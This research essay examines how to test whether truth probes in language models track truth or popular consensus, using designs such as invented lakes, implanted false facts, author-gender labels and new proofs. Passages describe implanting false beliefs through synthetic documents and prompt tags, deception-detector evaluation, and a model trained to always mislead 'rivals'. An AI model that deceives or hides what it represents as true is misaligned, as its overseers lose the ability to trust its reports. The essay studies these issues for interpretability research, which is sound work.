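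The corpus also has to make the logs stronger evidence than the guidebooks combined. Suppose a guidebook is right 60% of the time, which gives odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of its claim, and a log is right 95% of the time, or 19 to 1. Ten independent guidebooks that agreed would give odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and would outweigh the log. If all ten copied one earlier book, they would count as a single source, and the odds would favour the log by about 13 to 1. The documents should therefore make clear that the guidebooks copied each other.

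Stating this once may not be enough, since warnings about false documents had so little effect on the models. The training text could also include anchor chain lengths, diving times and other details that depend on a lake's real depth. The model could then predict the text better by learning the depths in the logs than by using those in the guidebooks.

Some pairs of lakes should appear only in the logs, and no guidebook should compare them. To judge these uncontested pairs, the model has to recall two depths and compare them, and *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found truth directions unreliable for statements that require computation. If the probe fails on the uncontested pairs, its failure on the contested ones is not evidence that it tracks testimony. If it succeeds on both, it has tracked conclusions that no document states. It could still be tracking what a careful human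 reader of the whole corpus would conclude, so the design cannot rule out every human simulator.

### Supplying the claim in the prompt

Implanting claims separately takes a new round of training for each one. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that accepts any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt. They trained it on synthetic documents about many claims, with each document preceded by its claim in the tag, and tested it on claims it had not seen in training. They also included true claims so that the tag would not become a sign of falsehood, much the same reason that Slocum and colleagues used true implants.

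They measured how often the model acted on a claim without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, this rate rose from 9% for the original Qwen3-8B to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. On some questions that required reasoning from the claim, the model did nearly as well as models trained on that claim alone. The model was less reliable when a user pushed back.

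Sutradhar and Roger also applied a Jacobian lens to the model's activations, which estimates which words an intermediate activation makes the model more likely to produce. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared. In the original model, these words stood out when it processed a false claim from the tag, but in the trained model they appeared no more strongly for false claims than for true ones.

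This is weaker evidence than a truth probe would give, because a model could represent a claim as false without moving towards any of those words. The training may also have weakened the signal in general, because the signal for false statements outside the tag was lower in the trained model than in the original, though not as close to zero as inside the tag.

With such a model, a researcher could put a claim in the tag in one run and its opposite in another, then compare the truth scores of the same sentence. This would measure the effect of testimony on thousands of claims without further training. But the model has learned to accept whatever the tag contains, so the results would probably overstate how much ordinary text affects a truth score.

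### Checking the belief without the probe

A more basic objection is that researchers can't judge a probe on an implanted claim unless they already know whether the model believes the claim, which is what the probe is supposed to find out. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) raise this problem for deception detectors in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They argue that establishing belief is about as hard in a specially finetuned model as in an ordinary one. If a model learns to give a wrong answer after a certain trigger, it may still represent the answer as false, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. The same doubt applies to Bob's answers in the Alice and Bob models.

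Even a prompt may change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have this effect. This makes the results for prompted models in *Believe It or Not* harder to interpret. The probe may have wrongly classed the prompted claims as true, or the models may have accepted the claims until someone argued against them.

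Slocum and colleagues use the standard truth probe as one of their measures of belief. This is reasonable if the probe already works, but the same result can't also be evidence that it works. The behavioural tests are separate evidence, and they agree with the probe on most claims. But a model can learn to pass behavioural tests. Sutradhar and Roger added a training stage that rewarded the model for acting on the tagged claim without mentioning the tag. The model's belief rate rose, but they warn that the model may only have learned to stop mentioning the tag.

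The invented lakes avoid part of this problem, because the researcher only needs to show that the model has learned the depths. The researcher can test this by having the model complete a new entry in a surveyor's log. If it writes about 60 metres for Lake Marn and 40 for Lake Sull, it has the information needed to contradict the guidebooks, whether or not it represents their claim as true. A probe that then scores Marn as deeper is drawing on that information despite the guidebooks. If the probe scores Sull as deeper instead, it may be tracking the guidebooks' claim, or the model may have given the guidebooks more weight than the logs.

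## Results no human knows

Even statements about the invented lakes cannot rule out the improved human simulator, which makes the best inference that people could make. Telling it apart from a direct translator requires statements whose truth people cannot work out. A truth probe would also be most useful for these statements, since people can check the others themselves.

Statements about results no human knows are the hardest test items to build. The truth label has to come from something other than human judgement, such as a calculation or an experiment. The model has to be able to represent whether the statement is true. The researcher also has to ask people what they think, because not knowing whether a statement is true is different from believing it is false.

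### What a human simulator would output

Burns proposed testing probes on questions that no human can answer, and expected a feature for human opinion to give probabilities around 50% on them. This is right only if people have no idea or are evenly split. They may instead share a wrong guess, or have evidence that usually leads them to the right answer.

Suppose a test has 100 questions, each with one true and one false answer, and a human simulator gives each answer the probability that people would give it.

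| People's answers | Score of the true answer | Score of the false answer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone makes the same wrong guess | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Guesses are evenly split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| People follow evidence that is right on 70 questions | 0.7 on 70 questions, 0.3 on 30 | 0.3 on 70 questions, 0.7 on 30 | 0.7 |

If a model represents every answer correctly, a direct translator has an AUROC of 1 in all three cases. If the model represents none of the answers, the translator's AUROC is about 0.5, the same as for a simulator of people whose guesses are evenly split. The clearest test therefore uses statements on which people share a wrong guess. Where people have some evidence, a probe's AUROC has to exceed that of the best inference they could make from it, not just 0.5.

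Surveys can also make ignorance look like error. Suppose that 80% of people say they don't know, 15% choose the false answer and 5% the true one. Three-quarters of those who chose an answer are wrong, but most people have no opinion. A survey should record "don't know" separately, then ask those people for their best guess and how confident they are.

### Computed facts

A calculator is enough to label "4,817 × 6,293 = 30,313,381" as true. Swapping two digits of the product that are two places apart gives a good false version, 30,318,331. It is about the right size and passes the check of comparing digit sums, so someone who relies on quick checks would find both answers equally plausible. Changing only the last digit would be too obvious, because 7 × 3 ends in 1, and changing only one of the other digits would usually fail the digit-sum check.

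Anyone with a pencil and a few minutes can work out the right answer to an arithmetic item, so these items separate truth only from quick human judgement. Larger numbers are harder for people, but also for the model. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can calculate before the sentence ends. A researcher should first check whether the model can choose the right answer without writing out any working.

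Letting the model write out its working creates a different problem. The working becomes part of the text, so a person or a human simulator that read it could reach the same answer.

Statements about prime numbers have the same difficulty, but they can be chosen so that people's guesses are uninformative. Few people can see that 1,000,001 is 101 × 9,901 while 1,000,003 is prime. Near one trillion, about 14% of the numbers that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 and are not multiples of three are prime. A person who knows this but does no further calculation would give every such number the same 14% chance of being prime, so a simulator of that person would have an AUROC of 0.5.

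Some facts take too much computation for a model to work out just by reading a sentence. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) describes a route of 855,597 units through 24,978 places in Sweden, which Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, and in May 2004 they proved that his was the shortest. The computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on one machine. Before it finished, people could infer that any shorter route would be only slightly shorter, but not whether one existed. A current model can only get the answer from text that reports it.

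Chess endgames are more promising, because chess networks learn to evaluate a position in a single pass. Computers have worked out the exact result of every position with up to seven pieces, hundreds of trillions in all, and people have looked at almost none of them. Strong players can also share a mistake. They long thought that a king and knight could draw against a king and two bishops by setting up a particular defence, until Ken Thompson's calculation in 1983 showed that the bishops still win.

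A researcher could show new positions to chess masters, ask whether each is a win or a draw, and compare a probe's scores with both the exact results and the masters' votes. The probed network should have learned from human games, because one that learned only by playing against itself has had no human opinions to copy.

### Author gender and unsupervised elicitation

Language models already do better than people at some tasks that need only a quick reading. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could bring out such an ability without using correct labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has the model label a set of examples, then uses those labels to prompt or fine-tune it.

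ICM looks for labels that the model can predict from each other. For a labelled set D of examples x with labels y, it calculates

P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples).

This score is high if the labels seem to follow a single concept that the model recognises. Labelling everything "true" would also be easy to predict, so Wen and colleagues subtract a count I(D) of simple contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem both labelled correct. The full score is

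U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D),

where α sets the balance between the two parts.

There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Label a few examples at random. Eight often worked well.
2. Choose another example and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the rest.
3. Repair any contradictions this creates, choosing the repair with the highest U.
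4. Keep the change if U rises. If U changes by a negative amount Δ, keep it with probability exp(Δ/T).

The "temperature" T starts at 10 and falls during the search. The search has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers U by 5 at the first step, but only about a 2% chance at the thousandth. Accepting such changes more often early on helps the search escape bad starting labels.

As with CCS, labels that followed popular opinion could score well. On TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 70B reached 90.9% accuracy after ICM, compared with 92.0% after training on correct labels and 63.0% for a CCS probe. But the model has probably read corrections of many of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

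The author-gender task is a better test because readers do badly at it. Each item has two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and the task is to pick the man's. The labels come from the bloggers' self-reported gender. Five annotators read 100 test pairs, and Wen and colleagues estimate human accuracy at 60%. ICM reached 79.7%, almost the same as the 80.5% from training on correct labels.

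If ICM also gets 80 of the annotators' 100 pairs right, it must be right on at least 20 of the 40 pairs that they got wrong, because they got only 60 right. It therefore cannot simply be reproducing their guesses. With 100 pairs, the human figure has a standard error of about five percentage points, which is much smaller than the 20-point gap.

The result does not rule out a human simulator that makes better inferences than the five hired readers. The blog corpus comes from research on how age and gender affect blogging, and someone who had studied the differences might do much better. The bloggers also knew the answers, and some may have given their gender on web pages that Llama's training text could include. Wen and colleagues could not check this because the training text is not public.

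ICM also uses the model's output probabilities, and Wen and colleagues compared it with CCS probes only on their other three tasks. A researcher could train a probe on ordinary true and false statements and test it on "A man wrote the first post". The roughly 40 pairs that the annotators got wrong would be the conflict items, but the survey would need more pairs to give a precise result.

Wen and colleagues compared the labels from ICM with correct labels they had randomly altered until both sets were equally accurate. The ICM labels gave better results, and the researchers suspect this is because these labels fit the model's understanding of correctness. If so, the errors in the ICM labels are systematic. A follow-up could compare them with the annotators' errors to show whether the model's understanding leans towards common opinion.

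ICM fails when nothing prompts the model to use the intended concept. Wen and colleagues made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and they always counted that one as better. They asked the model only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance. No model could have predicted this arbitrary preference, so the failure is only weak evidence about less arbitrary concepts such as truth.

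### Predicting the results of experiments

Experiments can supply truth labels that neither the model's developers nor other experts knew in advance. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) introduced BrainBench, a test that uses recent abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Each item pairs an original abstract with a version that reports a different result, and the task is to pick the original. Language models did this better than neuroscientists, and a model with further training on neuroscience papers did better still.

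The test in *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) counts the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice, without having the model answer a question. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a text. In the paper's illustration, the two versions have perplexities of 1.459 and 2.173, so the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives each token is about 69% in the first version and 46% in the second.

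BrainBench measures the probability a model assigns to a text, so by itself it provides no evidence about probes. Its results do suggest that the models have information the experts lacked or failed to use.

Some of that information may be about the editing. When someone changes a finding to its opposite, a phrase elsewhere in the abstract may still fit the original, or the new sentence may read less naturally. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* found that models trained on reversed text also did very well on BrainBench. Models therefore don't have to read in the order people do, but the result doesn't show what they rely on, because regularities in how the brain works and traces of editing would both remain in reversed text.

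A probe test could avoid the editing by starting from the plan of an experiment and putting both possible results into one template, such as "Blocking this receptor increased the animals' freezing" and the same sentence with "decreased". Across the test, "increased" and "decreased" should be correct equally often. Training a classifier on the wording alone would show whether any clues to the correct result remain.

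The researcher should also keep every item, because selecting only those the experts got wrong brings back the selection problem with crowd forecasts. The fit used for crowd forecasts can also test whether the probe's probability helps to predict results beyond the experts' vote. If it does, the probe is not just following the experts, but it could still be following the inference a neuroscientist would make after reading thousands more papers. The label also records only what one study reported, which may not replicate.

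### New mathematics with machine-checked proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that they cover 372 families of results from an evaluation of the model on about 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. For these results, the truth label does not depend on whether mathematicians find the proof convincing.

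The other results are less secure. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. A researcher should therefore use only results with Lean proofs. The withdrawn results can't serve as false statements, because a claim with a broken proof may still be true.

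#### What a Lean proof certifies

Lean checks a formal theorem, which may differ from the written manuscript. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The chatbot was supposed to translate this argument into Lean, but it found the correct roots and returned a valid proof of its own.

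Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In one lemma, the written version needs four more derivatives of a function than the result controls, while the Lean version needs five. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

This mismatch matters less for a truth label than for mathematicians who want to understand the proof. The label applies to the formal theorem, so the test sentence has to match that theorem, not the written argument. A sentence about the Navier–Stokes result could easily fail to match. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that the result concerns a fluid driven by an outside force, while most people use "the Navier–Stokes problem" to mean the version without one. The sentence "Smooth fluid flows can break down in finite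 time" would therefore be broader than the proven result.

The label still depends partly on human judgement, because a person has to compare the sentence with the theorem, though this is far easier than deciding whether the theorem is true. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) describes an outside check as compiling the code on a clean system, looking for hidden assumptions, and confirming that the formal statement is the intended one. By 20 September, it had found a report of a rebuild that checked the assumptions, but no announced check that the statement was the intended one.

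#### Results that contradict the experts

Many celebrated proofs would give only agreement items. In November, Zvi reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Lean community had verified a proof of the hypothesis. Even if this single commentator's report is right, most mathematicians already expected the hypothesis to be true, so a probe that tracked their opinion would pass.

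A refuted conjecture is more useful. The exponential time hypothesis, or ETH, concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, ETH states that there is a number c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time 2^(cn) for n variables. In October, OpenAI announced an algorithm whose exponent is at most a constant times

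n · (log log n / √log n).

The fraction in brackets approaches zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c. But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.71 for a million variables and still 0.36 for 10¹⁰⁰. Timing the algorithm on practical problems therefore could never show whether the statement is true, so the truth label depends entirely on the proof.

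Together with their denials, the two conjectures fill all four cells, provided that both proofs hold.

| | Most experts accepted | Most experts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "Every nontrivial zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part 1/2." | "Some algorithm solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time." |
| **False** | "Every algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time." | "Some nontrivial zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part other than 1/2." |

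"Every" and "some" each appear in one true and one false statement. But both accepted statements begin with "every", because mathematicians usually phrase conjectures as general rules. A probe that responds to that word would look like a consensus probe, so the set also needs conjectures that something exists.

The belief labels are rougher than the truth labels. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that people had long assumed ETH to be true, but The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* describes Ryan Williams, a leading complexity theorist, as a long-time sceptic. A survey from before the announcement would be a much better basis for the belief labels than either article.

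The evidence against ETH is strong but not final. The Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH, Anthropic released its own paper, and two computer scientists posted simpler proofs. Computational Complexity's post says it is safe to assume that ETH is false, although its author had not checked the proof. Williams is reviewing the proof with Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who first proposed ETH. They have warned that taking part does not mean they certify the proof, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*.

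#### Whether the model knows the answer

A model that can prove a theorem may not represent it as true when it first reads the statement. OpenAI used about ten thousand agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes proof. The average result among the 722 manuscripts took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. A low score on the statement alone could mean that the model had not yet worked out a proof.

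Putting the finished proof in the prompt gives the model the answer, but it also asserts the conclusion, and a probe might respond to that assertion, as it seems to do with claims in a system prompt. A better test would use a statement about the proof itself, such as "Every step above is valid." The researcher could place this statement after a section of a proof and after a copy with one sign reversed so that a step no longer follows. A reversed sign gives fewer clues that the text was altered than a rewritten abstract does. The useful pairs would be those in which experts, given a time limit, can't tell which version is valid.

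Some recent proofs may be beyond human judgement. According to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson believes that a machine-checked proof of a conjecture he helped propose is correct, although he doesn't fully understand it. But such proofs stop being beyond human judgement as people study and simplify them.

Results also stop being useful as tests after they become public. OpenAI says that its model refuted ETH on 16 October and that Lean confirmed the proof the next day. The announcement came on 26 October. For about ten days, a researcher at OpenAI could have tested the model while other experts still held their old opinion. Since then, experts have begun to change their minds, and any model trained on later text can learn the new consensus.

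Outsiders cannot run this test without access to the unreleased model's activations. They could use an older open model, but it may be unable to find the answer. A result would stay usable in the test for longer if it were kept secret, but nobody outside could then check its truth label. One example is OpenAI's 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory in physics, which a committee is reviewing before release.

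### Whether anyone already knew

Someone may already know a result that has not been published. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual genetic system in viruses that infect bacteria. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* describes how 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an odd-looking version of the enzyme.

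Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his group had been studying the same system for four years. The group had not published its findings, but it had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre said the group had shared key findings with Claude this way (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). He worries that Anthropic used this information to train later models.

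Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that Anthropic had used Mestre's work. After the Navier–Stokes proof, two mathematicians similarly alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denied.

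For a probe test, whether people's answer reached the model matters more than whether anyone knew the result. "These viruses carry a repeating DNA pattern next to the enzyme's gene" could still have been a useful item if Mestre's group had kept its findings on paper. But if the findings were in the training text, a high score might only show that the model had learned what a few specialists thought. A search of the literature can't distinguish these cases, and outsiders can't inspect the training data.

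In this dispute, the truth label covers only whether the pattern is there, which anyone with the DNA sequences can check. Nobody has established what the system does, so a claim that it edits genes can't yet be labeled true or false.

Random calculations make it much easier to show that a result is new. There are about 4 × 10¹⁵ different pairs of eight-digit numbers. Even if a training text of 20 trillion tokens contained nothing but their products, at ten tokens each, it would cover only about one pair in 2,000. A researcher can therefore be almost certain that the product of a randomly chosen pair was not in a model's training text. It is harder to find a calculation that the model can do while processing a single sentence but people can't do at all.

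## How the designs compare, and how to combine them

In the table below, a probe passes if it ranks true conflict items above false ones, and fails if it ranks them in the opposite order or no better than chance.

| Design | Truth label comes from | Belief label comes from | Can the model know the truth? | Main confound | A pass shows | A failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular misconceptions | reference works | a guess or a survey | usually, because the training text often corrects the error | the claim is a known myth | the probe does not follow the public | it may follow the public, if the model has the right answer |
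| Experts against the public | measurements, or the experts | surveys of both groups | usually | expert opinion matches the truth | the probe does not follow the public | it may follow the public or a political side |
| Beliefs of past eras | later science | old books, or a model's guess | a modern model can, a historical one often cannot | modern opinion matches the truth | the probe does not follow past opinion | it may follow old opinion or old evidence |
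| Events after the cutoff | the outcome | crowd forecasts | no, it can only forecast | selecting events by outcome | the model has evidence that the crowd's forecast lacks | little, because the model and the crowd may share their evidence |
| Invented speakers | arithmetic or reference data | the researcher's rule | yes | the speaker's name marks the errors | the probe does not follow the speaker | it follows the speaker or the model's output |
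| Implanted facts | the real world, or invented records | the synthetic documents | only from earlier text or the records | the model may have accepted the claim | testimony has not overridden the other evidence | the probe follows testimony, or the model accepts the claim |
| Results no human knows | calculation, proof or experiment | a survey taken before the result is public | uncertain | the model may not have worked out the answer | the probe uses information that people lacked | little, without proof that the model has the answer |

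### What the designs share

Misconceptions, surveys and history supply errors that people really make. But someone has usually written down the truth too, so a probe can pass the test by tracking what well-informed writers say. With invented speakers and implanted facts, the researcher knows exactly who believes what, but a model may represent an invented speaker's arithmetic differently from an opinion held by millions. With results that no human knows, there are no human statements of the answer for a probe to track, but it is hard to show that the model has the answer.

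These weaknesses differ, so a rival explanation that works in one design often fails in another. A probe that marks famous myths as false would pass a test built from misconceptions, but there are no famous myths about the invented lakes. A probe that detects traces of synthetic documents might pass a test built from implanted facts, but it would have nothing to detect in a trivia survey.

All seven designs address the same gap in the training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolated this gap in a small game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report correctly to an ally and reversed to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained on one label is identical to a probe trained on the other.

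The two labels are opposites in conversations with rivals, so the probe's AUROCs against them must add up to one. In a version of Gemma-2-9B that always misled rivals, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 against the truth at the final layer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the true bit was still in the activations. This second probe also had more training data, and the prompt stated the bit, so the probe may only have read a stored copy of it.

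The same arithmetic applies to truth and consensus. On conflict items, a probe with an AUROC of 0.70 when truth is the label has an AUROC of 0.30 when consensus is the label. Accuracy on agreement items doesn't predict which of the two a probe will follow on conflict items. In Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes from different prompts. Both were perfect on allies, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same set of conversations with rivals.

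### Honest uncertainty

Even a probe that reads only the model's own conclusions may score popular truths higher than unpopular ones. If many people deny a true statement, the training text probably contains arguments against it, and the denial is itself some evidence that the statement is false. A model that weighs this evidence sensibly will be less sure of the statement than of one nobody disputes.

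Suppose that a model gives these average probabilities to the statements in the four cells, and a probe reports them exactly.

| | Believed | Disbelieved |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| **False** | 0.20 | 0.03 |

The truth effect is 0.77 and the consensus effect is 0.17. A probe that added a little public opinion to a perfectly confident truth signal could produce the same four numbers. A consensus effect alone therefore doesn't show that the probe uses a consensus feature.

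*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) provides direct evidence that truth probes respond to the model's own judgement. Lu sampled eight answers to each of a large set of maths and film questions and kept one correct and one incorrect answer per question. He then asked the model, in a separate turn, whether each answer was correct, and kept the pairs where it gave a clear verdict on both. For example, a model might answer that 14 × 14 is 197 and then give a probability of 0.86 that this is right.

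The informative cases are wrong answers that the model accepts and correct answers that it rejects. Lu built directions from the difference between correct and incorrect answers, without using data on which answers the model accepted. In all eight tests across subjects, these directions ranked the accepted wrong answers above the rejected correct ones. The tests covered four models with up to 14 billion parameters.

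This is a problem for anyone who wants to detect correct answers, but a direct translator would behave the same way. It also means that a fair test for consensus has to hold the model's own judgement constant.

### Matching items on the model's confidence

One way to do this is to pair statements that the model is equally confident about but that people accept at different rates. In the trivia survey by Prelec and colleagues, for example, far more people accepted that the femur is the longest bone than that Portuguese is the official language of Mozambique. If a model answers both questions correctly in nine samples out of ten, a probe that reads only the model's conclusions should score the two statements about equally. A probe that also uses public opinion should score the femur statement higher.

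With many statements, a researcher can add m, the model's measured confidence that a statement is true, to the earlier fit of probe scores to survey results. The researcher fits s ≈ α + δ·m + γ·b separately to the true statements and the false ones. A positive γ would suggest a consensus feature.

This works only if m is accurate. Suppose that a probe reports the model's actual confidence and nothing else. Let r be the correlation between that confidence and b, and let λ be the share of the variation in m that reflects actual confidence instead of noise. With all variables measured in standard deviations, and s fitted to the actual confidence plus noise in m, the false consensus effect is

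γ = r(1 − λ) / (1 − λr²).

If r is 0.5, γ is 0.5 when the measure is pure noise and zero when it is perfect. When λ is 0.25, γ is 0.40, so matching removes only a fifth of the false effect.

Stated confidence may be about that noisy. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, measured the confidence of five small Qwen2.5 models in three ways: a number from 0 to 100, one of five phrases, and a choice between answering and passing. Two equally good measures of the same thing should correlate at λ, but these correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. The models gave a number of at least 90 in 87% of cases. A correct answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, so answering at 90% confidence would earn 0.7 points on average, but the models still passed on 27% of the questions where they gave at least 90.

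Agreement between sampled answers is a better measure than stated confidence. On questions where all measures were available, Ghosh and colleagues found that it separated correct answers from incorrect ones about twice as well. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) selects its test items by asking each question five times and discarding questions where the model's answer is wrong. But even if all five answers had to be correct, about a third of the questions that a model gets right only 80% of the time would pass.

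Samples can also agree even when the model's answer is easy to overturn. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) describes a model that always gave the same correct answer about a vice-president of the IMU, but switched to a different name when the prompt showed other people agreeing on it. Two statements with equal agreement between samples could therefore differ in how much public opinion affects the model's answers, which the matching is meant to control. The paper proposes also checking whether the model is consistent about related facts, such as what the answer implies.

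The measures are also weakest on misconceptions, which matter most for a consensus test. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with two measures based on a model's output, one of which was the variation in its sampled answers. The probes did about as well on standard questions but far better on misconceptions designed to mislead models.

Matching can also hide a real consensus effect if the model's answers themselves lean towards popular opinion. Such a model would have to be surer of an unpopular truth than of a popular one to answer both equally well. A probe with the same lean would then score the matched statements equally and appear unaffected by consensus. Researchers should therefore report the consensus effect with and without matching, and repeat the matching with several measures of confidence.

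### Transfer between kinds of truth

A probe could also fail on conflict items because the model represents truth differently there. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues built sets of statements for five kinds of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as what follows from two premises
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
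- ethical, such as whether an action is wrong

In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of these sets worked well on the others.

Ying and colleagues also built an "expectation-inverted" set, which puts ordinary true and false statements after the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." The user now expects falsehoods, so the researchers count the true statements as lies. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on this set and on sycophantic lies.

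Because the labels in the inverted set are reversed, a probe that followed literal truth would score near 0 on it, and one that followed what the user expected would score near 1. The actual score of 0.55 fits neither. A probe trained on the inverted set scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, which means it usually ranked false statements above true ones. This would be expected if it had partly learned literal truth in reverse.

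Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all the sets together, and it did about as well on each set as a probe trained on that set alone. They conclude that truth directions range from general to specific, and that a general one can exist even when probes transfer poorly.

A probe trained on agreement items, where truth and consensus match, can fail on conflict items, where they differ, for the same reason that probes fail on negated statements. If a model has a truth feature and a consensus feature of equal strength, the probe learns their sum, which is zero for every conflict item. The truth feature alone would classify all the conflict items correctly. An AUROC of 0.5 on conflict items therefore shows only that this probe failed to isolate truth, and the model may still have a general truth feature.

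Joint training can find the truth feature, but the probe then learns from labelled conflict items, so its success on similar items is much weaker evidence that the model represents truth. The model may also have no single truth feature. If it had one feature that tracked truth only in logic, another only in fiction and so on, a linear probe could add them together and succeed on every kind of conflict in its training data. Such a probe would fail on a new kind of conflict, because none of the features it added would track truth there.

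Ying and colleagues' other results leave this possibility open. They found five general directions in their joint data, all perpendicular to each other, and each worked across the sets. They also tested how shifting Llama 3.1 8B's activations along different directions affected its preference for correct answers to factual questions. Shifting along most of the specific directions slightly increased the preference, while shifting along the general direction slightly reduced it. Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be a combination of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output.

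Their method for comparing directions is useful for truth and consensus too. The ordinary cosine between two probe directions treats every dimension alike, although activations vary along fewer than 100 of the model's 8,192 dimensions to any great extent. Ying and colleagues weighted the dimensions by their variation in the test data:

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on those statements. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

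The two measures can give nearly opposite results. If activations have a variance of 10,000 along the first dimension and 1 along the second, the directions (1, 10) and (1, −10) have an ordinary cosine of −0.98 but a weighted cosine of +0.98. This is another reason to discount the near-zero cosine between the truth and past-belief directions in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*.

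### A combined protocol

A researcher could combine the designs as follows:

1. Choose a capable model and record, for every test statement, whether it has the right answer and how confident it is.
2. Train a truth probe on agreement items only, then fix its direction and layer.
3. Train a separate consensus probe to distinguish believed from disbelieved statements while holding truth fixed.
4. Test both probes on conflict items from several designs.
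5. Keep one design out of all training and tuning, and test on it last. Repeat with a different design held out.
6. Shift the model's activations along each direction and measure what changes.

The choice of model matters because a weak one may have no consistent truth direction. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, probes trained on affirmative statements failed on the negated versions for all six topics in Llama-2-7B but succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In a control from the same paper, replacing a model's weights with random numbers lowered probe scores from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes had not created the truth signal themselves.

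A researcher who chooses the layer after seeing the conflict results could pick the one that gives the preferred answer. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* instead compares layers by training on all but one of its ordinary truth datasets, testing on the remaining one, and repeating this for each dataset. In Llama 3.3 70B, the average AUROC was 0.852 at layer 30 but 0.700 at layer 32. Probes that agree on ordinary items can disagree on conflicts, so the researcher should also train several and report all their results.

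Training the consensus probe on agreement items alone would make it identical to the truth probe. It needs equal numbers of statements from all four cells, labeled by belief. These include conflict items, which is one reason to test the probe on a design that contributed no conflict items to its training data.

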